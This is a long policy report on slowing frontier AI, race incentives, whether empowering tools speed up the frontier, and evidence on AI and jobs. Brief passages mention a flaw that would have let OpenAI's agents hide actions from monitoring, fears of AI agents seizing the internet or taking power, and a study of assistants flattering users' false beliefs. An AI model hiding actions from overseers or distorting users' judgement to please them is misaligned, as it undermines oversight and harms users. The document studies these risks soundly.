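Slowing AI requires giving someone the power to do it, so Drago and Laine's fear of concentrated power applies to several of these designs. Under Amodei's proposed law, regulators could block a model's training or release. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold this power. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also expects the established labs to write rules that keep newcomers out.

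David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small companies can't. Amodei's law would partly avoid this problem because, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier companies. A small firm that adapts a model for dentists would be exempt, but a start-up that grew to reach the frontier would face rules its rivals helped write.

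There are also reasons to doubt that Anthropic wants a strict law. Diario TI cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who says the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the proposal in Amodei's November essay would let states go further than Congress in most areas. If the leading companies shape the law, the resulting slowdown could protect their position without making AI much safer.

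Buterin's weekly signatures would at least keep any government from shutting down only its rivals. But if all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing, or demand something in return for its signature. This danger is probably smaller than that of a monopoly on powerful AI, but hospitals and power companies that depended on the hardware would have reason to worry about it.

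Outside evaluators concentrate less power, because they observe a model without owning or controlling it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have already found a flaw that would have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But Mowshowitz thinks the labs have not granted the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators can't see how fast a company is improving its models, they can't tell rival companies whether it is keeping an agreement.

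An international agreement faces a harder version of the same problem. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". China has some reason to be suspicious. American models are sometimes 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and if both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead. American negotiators might have to offer China something else, such as access to safety research or some of the benefits of American models.

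The Toda Peace Institute objects to starting with a coalition of democracies. It recommends a United Nations process on verification, using methods from arms control, which rival states have used despite little mutual trust. This could take years, and Amodei's worst fears concern the next few months. But the two approaches are compatible, because American companies could slow down and give up part of their lead while diplomats negotiate a wider agreement.

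### Whether talk of an unavoidable race helps to cause one

In the table above, A should race whatever it expects B to do, so telling A that the race is unavoidable doesn't change its best choice. But suppose both developers are so afraid of losing control of their models that racing alone is worth 2 points to them instead of 4. Each then prefers to slow down if the other does, because slowing together is worth 3 points, but still prefers to race if the other races, because that is worth 1 point and slowing alone is worth 0.

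A's decision depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will slow down, A can expect 1.8 points from slowing down and 1.6 from racing, so it slows down. If A thinks the chance is 40%, it can expect 1.2 from slowing down and 1.4 from racing, so it races. The tipping point is 50%. A year of articles about an unstoppable race could lower both developers' estimates below 50%, and they would then race even though both wanted to slow down.

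It is hard to know which set of numbers is closer to the truth. The company in Lawfare's article says it would slow down if others verifiably did, which fits the second set. But a company with the first set of preferences might make the same promise to sound responsible if it expected its rivals never to meet the condition. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could seize the internet is better evidence for the second set, if he means it, because someone who believes that has little to gain from racing alone.

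Public statements can raise expectations as well as lower them. Schulman wrote that he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A lab director who privately wants to slow down may still race because she doesn't know that other labs' directors want to slow down too. After Amodei published his first essay, Altman agreed within hours. Perhaps he had been waiting for a rival to say it first, though the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI a reason to look cautious.

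False optimism would be harmful too. If A slows down because it wrongly expects B to follow, A gains nothing and B's models are no safer. So people who believe that rivals will keep racing should say so and give their evidence. But what the companies say can change the forecast. When Zuckerberg said in September that the industry doesn't need to coordinate, every other lab had a new reason to expect Meta to keep racing.

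## Whether building empowering tools speeds up frontier AI

People who build empowering tools can speed up frontier AI even if they don't advocate doing so. A charity that builds negotiation software may develop a training method that frontier developers copy, or its success may persuade investors to put more money into AI. Critics who raise this concern think the harm from such side effects can outweigh the tool's benefits.

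Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the risk is small for negotiation software and larger for tools that automate research, because the two kinds of tools could have different effects on how soon very powerful AI arrives.

### How work on a tool reaches the frontier

Developers can most easily reuse a technique if it fixes a weakness that also holds back their own models. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to tools for AI safety research. Current models reason poorly about messy questions where nobody can check the answer. This makes them bad at judging safety plans and worse at AI research, so a method that fixed it for safety researchers would probably help everyone else too. The post gives the example of telling a model to think step by step. This began as a small trick for getting better answers, but it worked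 on many kinds of problems and led to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

Negotiation software looks less likely to speed up frontier AI, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it could affect timelines only through publicity, investment and talent. That may be too optimistic if a charity writes a test that scores agreements and a developer trains a model against it. The model may get better at working out what people want and planning several moves ahead, which is useful in many other jobs. If the charity instead spends the same money on privacy and on winning a foreign ministry's trust, it gives developers very little they can use in training. So a tool's effect on frontier AI depends on how people build it as well as on what it is for.

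Tools can bring money to frontier companies in two ways. A popular tool may convince investors that AI is profitable, and some of them will then invest in frontier companies. A tool that runs on a frontier company's model also earns that company fees with each use, which it can spend on training and data centres. In the short run, though, a chip that is running a tool can't also train a model, so heavy use can slow training until the company buys more chips. Meta's plan to give customers most of its computing power would both raise money and leave fewer chips for training. A tool that runs on people's own computers would do little of either.

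Building tools can also slow frontier AI by occupying engineers, such as one who spends two years on negotiation software instead of frontier models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt count this effect as lengthening timelines. But a company that starts out building tools can end up supplying a model developer with experienced staff. Drago and Laine went from Workshop Labs to Thinking Machines, and SpaceX now owns Cursor.

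### When an earlier tool is worth an earlier frontier

For a tool that does affect timelines, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt compare the benefit of having it sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if powerful AI came later. Suppose the work brings a tool forward by *b* months, and each extra month with the tool is worth *B*. Suppose it also brings the frontier forward by *s* months, and each month of lost preparation costs *C*. The work pays only if

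*bB* > *sC*

Two examples with invented numbers show how much depends on *s*. Suppose a charity brings a negotiation tool forward by six months and the frontier by 0.1 months, or about three days. The world gains 6*B* and loses 0.1*C*, so the work is worthwhile if *C* is less than 60*B*. Someone who thinks a month of preparation is worth fifty times as much as a month with the tool should support it. Now suppose a research-automation tool also arrives six months early but brings the frontier forward by two months. This work is worthwhile only if *C* is less than 3*B*. The same person should oppose it, because the loss would be 100*B* and the gain only 6*B*.

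People who disagree about AI risk will choose very different values for *C*. Someone who mainly expects faster AI to cure diseases may think *C* is negative, which makes spillover a benefit. Someone who expects a disaster will make *C* very large, but a tool with a small enough *s* is still worth building. If the tool draws so much talent away from frontier work that *s* is zero or negative, it is worth building however large *C* is.

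The formula gives every month equal value, which is often wrong. In the earlier example, finishing the DNA-screening software in May instead of August meant it was running before the dangerous model came out in June. But if the same work also brought the model forward by three months, to March, there would again be two months without protection. Everyone else preparing for the model would also lose three months. The LessWrong post makes this last point about people campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify one, since their work needs time and better AI may not help them much.

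Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give no figure for *s*, and the LessWrong post argues from the similarity between two kinds of research but doesn't measure any speed-up. Measuring it would be hard because a researcher would have to know how fast frontier AI would have advanced without the tool. The most detailed estimates come from a dispute over an older technique.

### Training from human feedback

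In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, developed it for safety. He wanted researchers to have a basic, working way of making AI do what people want before they moved on to supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release and started the commercial boom in chatbots.

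In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research. He thought simpler training on good example conversations would have had nearly the same commercial effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to three things: OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with ordinary users, OpenAI had made it much easier to try, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

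Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without human feedback and which he considered too badly behaved to sell. That is some evidence for his view, but it relies on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

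They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. John Schulman led the team that built ChatGPT, and Christiano was confident that Schulman would have used human feedback or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Schulman's signature on the *Pacing the Frontier* letter three years later makes Habryka's reply a little more plausible.

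If others would soon have done the work, the spillover is small, but so is the benefit. A tool that a company would have released a month later anyway has a *b* of at most one month, however useful it is. People who defend a project by saying its side effects would have happened anyway therefore have to explain why its benefits wouldn't have. One commenter made a similar objection to Christiano's work, arguing that it had either made no difference or done harm. Christiano replied that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to compare the size of the good and bad effects.

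Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing when they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and he estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly into building general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

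On Christiano's estimate, *s* was between about 0.23 and 0.92 months. For a tool that arrived six months early and had the same effect on the frontier, the break-even value of *C* would be between 6.5 and 26 times *B*. But very few tools will attract as much money and attention as ChatGPT did. A treaty-inspection system with a dozen government customers would probably have a far smaller *s*, even if Christiano's estimate is several times too low. Habryka had guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up timelines only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on trying to build general AI, though he was very unsure. These guesses date from early 2023, and they apply better to a famous product than to a technique that developers might reuse for years.

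Another reason Christiano didn't worry much about a small speed-up was that much of the time gained by avoiding it would have been lost later. If safety researchers had kept AI less useful, he argued, people would have underestimated it for longer, and companies would have invested more abruptly once they noticed its potential. Another commenter answered that it would be better still if people noticed and then agreed not to rush. If such an agreement is possible, delaying the frontier gains more time than Christiano supposed.

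### Solving the problems that delay a release

Work on a tool can also speed up deployment by removing a reason to wait. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from problems that are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see a serious unsolved problem in it. Once the visible problems are solved, leaders release the system, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible safety problems may do little good or even cause harm.

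Suppose a bank won't let AI agents manage its accounts because they make errors that its auditors notice. A start-up builds a tool that catches the errors, and the bank hands the accounts over to the agents. Ten years later, nobody at the bank understands the accounts well enough to overrule the agents. The tool worked, but it let the bank give up control before anyone had dealt with the loss of skill.

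Dai's argument depends on leaders stopping when they see a problem. A commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. A case from 2026 fits his argument better. OpenAI paused training when it found a security flaw and resumed after 11 days of repairs. Better security tools could have ended the pause sooner, as Dai's argument implies, but they could have moved one company's training forward by 11 days at most.

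Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make something better because others will respond badly. Dai replied that people who build more capable AI could defend their work the same way, since it too is harmful only if someone deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that every improvement has a large side effect. Fixing one visible problem doesn't change the release date if five others still prevent release.

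Dai thinks the most valuable work is making obscure problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Some empowering tools could do this. If a forecasting system with a good record warned the bank's directors that their staff were losing the ability to check the agents, the directors would have a reason to delay deployment. Dai's argument therefore supports some of the tools for judgement that Forethought wants.

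### AI that does safety research

Dai says he had the idea while trying to understand why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, was joining Anthropic. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues for building tools very close to the frontier. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, AI helps people make AI safe, judge its risks and restrain its development, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the same purposes. He expects safety to fall behind if AI speeds up only the first loop while people do the safety research by hand.

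Carlsmith hopes for a period in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet take power from humanity. He suggests this may be the best time to hold back frontier development, because researchers could use the extra months to do safety work with very capable assistants. During an earlier pause, research would be slower and done mostly by humans. He admits that the period he hopes for may be too short to use, or may never come.

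In a footnote, Carlsmith lists worries that match all three of the critics' charges. The idea could give people an excuse to build dangerous AI, the work could speed up AI capabilities, and it could distract from restraint. He calls restraint extremely important even if the plan to use AI labour works, and thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

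Spillover is a serious worry here because, as Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), experimental safety research resembles experimental work on capabilities, so a system that can run one kind of experiment can probably run the other. He adds that developers need automated experiments for their own purposes. If they will build the automation anyway, a charity that pays to use it for safety adds little to frontier capabilities, but a charity that builds better automation itself may add a good deal.

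There are also reasons to think automation would help capabilities first. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, while people have to judge alignment and may get it wrong. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt at greater capability, but a failure of alignment might be final. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. If that forecast is right, a general research tool has a large *s* and its benefits for safety come late.

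People who want to build such tools sometimes reply that they couldn't speed up the frontier if they tried, because companies have already spent billions looking for improvements. The LessWrong post answers that many of the same people think their own research will be easy because the companies have ignored it. If safety research overlaps with capabilities research, a safety improvement that the companies have missed is also a capabilities improvement they have missed. The post recommends that researchers ask critics to look for dangerous uses of their work, and that they decide in advance what to do with risky results. For example, a charity that builds a research tool could publish the safety findings and keep the training method private, though this would make it harder for other safety researchers to check or improve the tool.

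## Whether a faster frontier helps people more than it displaces them

A better frontier model can greatly improve negotiation software, even if that software does very little to advance frontier AI. The same model can improve a system that replaces the negotiators just as much. So anyone who supports faster frontier AI for the sake of such tools needs a reason to think it will improve them more than it improves the systems that displace people.

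### A model with two lags

Nobody puts all of a new model's abilities to use on the day it comes out. Suppose displacing systems trail the frontier by 6 months, because a company only has to connect the model to a task it already understands. Suppose empowering tools trail it by 18 months, because people also have to learn what the model is good for and rearrange their work around it. If the frontier gains *g* units of capability a year, the tools are behind the displacing systems by

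*g* × (18 − 6)/12 = *g* units

If *g* is 10, then after three years the frontier has reached 30 units, the displacing systems 25 and the tools 15, so the tools are 10 units behind the displacing systems. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the figures are 60, 50 and 30, and the tools are 20 units behind. If the lags were swapped, the tools would be 10 units ahead at the slower speed and 20 ahead at the faster one. A faster frontier widens whatever gap exists, so it helps people only if the tools already reach them before the displacing systems do.

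These numbers are invented, and real products don't fall into two groups with one lag each. The model also holds the lags fixed, although better AI could shorten them, for example by writing most of a tool's code. If doubling the frontier's speed also halved both lags, the gap would stay at 10 units, but AI may not shorten every part of a lag. For example, if both kinds of product take 6 months to build, and people need another 12 months to learn to use a tool and trust it, halving the building time gives lags of 3 and 15 months. These are still 12 months apart, so the gap doubles.

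Another omission is that people sometimes care only how good a tool is, not how it compares with other systems. A deaf customer who wants to follow a phone call needs captions that are accurate enough, and she doesn't care if some other system is 20 units better. She gains from a faster frontier, which brings the tools to 30 units in three years instead of 15. The gap does matter to a call-centre worker with the same tools, because she competes with the displacing systems for her job. Even if Zuckerberg is right that individuals will gain new capabilities quickly, many could still lose ground at work.

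### Which lag is longer

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) offers some evidence on how long the lags are in practice. Three economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, from dental practices to hedge funds. About two thirds of the companies were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, as Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports, and one interviewee described buying AI credits instead of hiring. A company can leave a vacancy unfilled without reorganising anything. Nine companies had also cut contractors, and one financial firm had dropped well over a hundred overseas data processors and developers. Companies could easily hand this work to AI because they had already described it precisely enough to send it abroad.

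According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the most valuable uses of AI took longer to set up and almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. At the companies that did best, employees took charge of whole processes, and developers began helping to plan products and talking to customers. This fits the assumption that displacement comes first.

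However, companies found it slow to replace entire jobs too. Only two had eliminated a role and laid someone off. Building a reliable automated system takes experts, and experts don't want to build their own replacements. When one company tried to double its expert reviewers' output with automated approvals, the reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards. Newer models made much of the AI software that companies had bought obsolete within months, so a faster frontier can also waste some of the work that goes into displacing people. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, and the economists chose them for variety, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

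Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a 2025 reply to the automation company Mechanize, gives a reason to expect the lags to favour people. Large companies buy software on fixed cycles, so developers who sell to them get slow feedback. Consumer products have many more customers and improve faster. This is a good reason to expect tools to improve quickly once they exist, but people may still take a long time to learn to use them well.

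How long people take to benefit from a new tool is hard to say. In the *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 4 points after adjusting for the task, the model, the country and other differences. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. The experienced users may have learned from practice, or people who found Claude useless may have left. If practice explains the difference, the small gap suggests that new users get much of the benefit straight away, and that the lag for simple tools is well below 18 months.

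### Whether automation has to win

Giving tools a head start matters less if full automation will happen whatever anyone does. Writing for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that it will, and they call the choice between tools and full automation a "false choice". Someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in every room they clean, they argue, but a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. They think this reasoning applies to virtually every job, so they expect AI to assist workers while its abilities are limited and replace them later.

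Barnett and colleagues also argue that nobody can steer technology away from this for long. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 when, working on different continents, they found the same way to smelt aluminium. Governments have held back nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues think that was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

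Drago answers with exceptions. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal on price, as it now can. He hopes to do the same for AI that assists people. He argues that many workers will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that these tools should get cheaper as more people buy them, as solar panels did. He also argues that good AI researchers are so scarce that their choice of employer affects which technology arrives first.

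The solar comparison has a weakness, because solar panels and coal plants sell the same electricity, so solar could win once panels were cheap enough. Clients of an accountant who uses a tool have to cover her salary as well as the tool. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year, her tool costs $10,000 a year, and she serves 100 clients, which comes to $700 per client. Even if the tool became free, the cost would be $600 per client, and an autonomous system that did the same work for $300 would undercut her. To compete, she would have to serve more than 200 clients at a lower price, or persuade some clients to pay extra for her judgement. If every accountant served twice as many clients, the same demand would support half as many accountants.

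Drago's argument about talent has also weakened since 2025. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six times as many hours as its employees. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisations. If agents do that much of the work, a company may lose less when a researcher leaves, but it still needs people to direct the agents. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

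Mechanize's argument has its own gap, about timing. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and in a race a delay can matter a great deal. As with the shops that closed on Sundays, a rule that bound both Hall and Héroult could have delayed the discovery, even though neither could have delayed it by stopping alone. The cleaning example also works best where people only want the output. A town doesn't elect a mayor to get as many decisions per hour as possible, although a mayor may come to rely on machines that provide them.

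Barnett and colleagues want to speed up full automation because they expect it to bring cures for diseases and enormous wealth. But Drago quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett that there is about a one in three chance of wages crashing below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize expects investments, charity and government payments to support people if that happens. Someone who trusts those sources of income may find this a reasonable case for speed, but Mechanize is arguing for abundance and accepts that people's work will stop giving them any leverage.

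Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work, and adds that Mechanize can't guarantee its own either. He also expects companies to lose interest in tools for workers once automation has taken many workers' incomes, because those workers will no longer be able to pay for them. He concludes that people should build the tools now. A faster frontier could make the market for these tools collapse sooner, so his argument doesn't support speeding up the frontier.

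### How people use Claude

Data on how people use AI can be evidence about individual capability (what one person can do), bargaining power (what she can get from an employer or client by threatening to leave), and collective influence (what people can decide together). A person can gain in one of these and lose in another.

The Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input, such as asking Claude to translate a text or redo an email in a more casual tone. In augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check their work or tries to learn something. On Claude.ai, the service for ordinary users, augmentation rose from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Companies that connect Claude to their own software delegate more,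 and in September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of those uses as automation.

The business figure had fallen sharply by February, but this may not mean people had become more involved. A lot of coding work had moved into the same traffic, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits one job into many small requests that the Index counts separately.

These percentages describe individual capability at best. If a nurse works closely with Claude and her hospital then needs half as many nurses, all her conversations still count as augmentation. If a shopkeeper lets Claude fill in her tax return, that counts as automation, even though she has lost no work she wanted to keep. Workers' bargaining power depends on which tasks remain. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives two of Anthropic's examples. Travel agents would lose the planning to AI and keep the ticketing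 and payments, while property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations. This would probably make property managers harder to replace and travel agents easier to replace.

The latest edition, from June 2026, somewhat supports the idea that developers can steer between the two. Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat products, and a difference of 0.26 remained among conversations that used the same class of model. So a product's design seems to affect how much people decide for themselves, even when the model is the same. Part of the difference may come from users, since people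 who want to delegate have a reason to open Claude Code. But a developer that wanted to keep people involved could change the product without waiting for a better model.

In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data from about 9,700 people, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and those who automated most were the most likely to say so. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. Both forecasts may be wrong, and the respondents are an unusual group, since about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Still, their answers suggest that AI could help established workers while hurting people who want to join them.

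### Young workers and bargaining power

Employment data point the same way. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, from 2025, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that entry-level employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to augment their work.

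The rival explanation is that interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring juniors. The 2025 version partly addressed this, because the decline remained when the economists excluded technology companies and controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm. But a firm that needs to save money may cut junior programmers before junior caretakers for reasons other than AI, so the question isn't settled.

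Anthropic's own study of the labour market found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, and only suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers had slowed, by an estimated 14%. TechInformed notes that the slowdown is barely statistically significant, and that some of the young workers may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. The lack of a rise in unemployment is also less reassuring than it sounds, because official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, which leaves out students who put off graduating because nobody is hiring.

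Anthropic's hiring shows a much larger change. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires. Anthropic had tripled in size within a year and its technical hiring still grew overall, so it may have wanted experienced people for reasons other than AI. But around a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so this is better evidence of what could happen at other companies than of what has already happened there.

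All this mainly affects workers' bargaining power. A graduate with Claude can do more than a graduate could five years ago, but an employer who doesn't need to hire her has no reason to offer her much. If companies stop training juniors, experienced workers will be scarce in ten years and could ask for more money. But if AI can do their work by then, which a faster frontier makes more likely, the shortage won't help them.

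### More code, but few extra users

MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, a team that used to make 100 code changes and 10 releases would now make up to 280 changes but only 13 releases, and might not gain many users.

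The most likely reason is that programmers still have to review the code, decide what is worth building and find someone who wants it. Financial Express reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, while deals per salesperson rose 1.7 times. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply afterwards. But more code isn't necessarily better, and the engineers who adopted agents may have been the ones with the most to gain from them.

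Counts of releases and downloads also leave out the tools that people make for themselves. One Anthropic sales representative used AI to build a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three to four hours, and they make her better at her job. Interviewees for *Working with AI* described 100 such internal tools in detail. According to Under30CEO, 20 of them replaced purchased software and 80 automated tasks that people used to do by hand. Automating a task saves the sales representative time if she used to do it herself, but if an assistant did it for her, he may lose his job.

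These results are good evidence that individuals can do more, though the gain is smaller than the amount of code suggests. If people can't review all the code they already have, getting a model that writes even more of it sooner won't help them much. They would gain more from better ways to check code and decide what to build. A model that needed no reviewer would raise output a lot, but it would do so by taking the decision away from them.

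That point may be further off than the figures for code suggest. Mechanize itself observes in *How to fully automate software engineering* that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already write nearly all machine code but came nowhere near eliminating software jobs. AI could likewise write most code for some time while people still decide what the code should do.

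### When an assistant weakens its user's judgement

An assistant can also reduce its user's ability to judge and decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to find out how often this might happen. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes the three kinds of distortion they looked for. The assistant may confirm a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. It may make a moral judgement for the user, for example by calling her partner "toxic" and telling her what to do about the relationship. Or it may write a romantic message that she sends word for word.

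Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even if the rate were one in two thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases a day. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. This result is more worrying because developers use people's preferences to train their models. A company that trains an assistant to please its users could unintentionally make it worse for their judgement, and satisfied users wouldn't complain.

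The analysis is limited because a transcript shows what the assistant wrote but usually not what the user did afterwards. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message may already have decided what she wants to tell her partner, so the assistant only helps her word it. If she hadn't decided, she loses individual capability because she gets less practice in working out whether to send the message, though she can also gain capability because she now has a better message.

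Collective influence could suffer too. If millions of voters asked the same few assistants who was right in a public dispute, and accepted the answer because it fit something they already thought, they would have less chance of changing each other's minds. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor the studies of jobs and coding measured this. That is a serious gap in the evidence, since a country's workers could be skilled and well paid but have very little say in how it was run.

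Komissarov thinks people can learn to resist these distortions, roughly as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. In his courses, students first trust AI too much, then catch it making mistakes that matter to them, and then learn when to accept an answer and when to check it. He argues that being fooled teaches people better than warnings alone. His evidence is weak because it consists of informal observations of his own students. But a related method worked against misinformation on a large scale. Researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users and found that viewers became better at spotting those techniques.

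Komissarov suspects that AI takes more practice than a short video can provide. If he is right, faster models can't shorten this part of the tools' lag and might even lengthen it. A student who has spent a term learning where one model goes wrong has to start again when the next one goes wrong somewhere else.

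## Whether the promise of tools weakens support for other measures

The crowding-out objection is that the promise of a tool can persuade people or their representatives to stop asking for other measures. This can leave the tool's users worse off even if the tool helps all of them. A promise can have this effect years before anyone builds the tool, so evidence about how well tools work doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

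### Three ways it could happen

The promise of better tools might make the public feel less urgency about other measures. A bookkeeper who expects an AI tutor to retrain her may worry less about losing her job, and then care less about a party's plan to tax automation. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing people to read about such tutors, then asking them and a comparison group whether they support the tax. Asking both groups again a month later would be better still, because people forget most of what they read in surveys.

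The promise of tools might draw policymakers' limited attention away from other measures. If a committee has twelve days for hearings and spends four on AI tutors in schools, it has eight left for liability. A researcher could look for evidence of this effect in calendars, staff hours and abandoned drafts, but would also need a similar legislature that had no tutoring programme and made more progress on liability. A hearing on AI tutors could also draw attention to liability, since it may lead someone to ask who pays when a tutor harms a child.

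Companies might use the promise of better tools to argue against rules. This can work even if the public stays just as worried, because the argument only has to give legislators a respectable reason to vote no. Showing that companies make the argument is much easier than showing that it had any effect, which requires knowing how legislators would have voted without hearing it. Researchers could send the argument to a random half of legislators' offices and compare how the two halves vote, or compare drafts of a bill from before and after a lobbyist's visit.

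### What the advocates of tools ask for

If the promise of tools always displaced other measures, the people who make it would presumably leave those measures out. The table compares five prominent documents or bodies of work. This report has already discussed four of them at length. The fifth is the open-weights letter of July 2026, which Nvidia and Meta signed. The letter calls on governments to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation methods. It acknowledges that nobody can recall a model once it is public, but it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and opposes premature restrictions on open models.

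| | Frontier speed | Regulation | Redistribution | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Treats slowing as one part of a portfolio | Suggests tools for checking agreements | Makes no specific proposal | Makes no specific proposal |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Opposes both a pause and the shortest route to full automation | Wants checks on DNA orders and a ban on AI company directors | Wants preparations to share AI profits | Wants many people to own and run AI |
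| Buterin | Wants the ability to cut computing power for one to two years | Would start with liability rules | Makes no specific proposal | Favours decentralised technology |
| Meta | Rejects policies that delay American releases | Prefers early government access to a fixed review | Offers free tools and a fund for towns near its data centres | Plans to release some open models |
| Open Weights letter | Takes no position on the overall pace | Opposes premature restrictions on open models | Seeks computing power for start-ups and researchers | Wants customers to control the copies they run |

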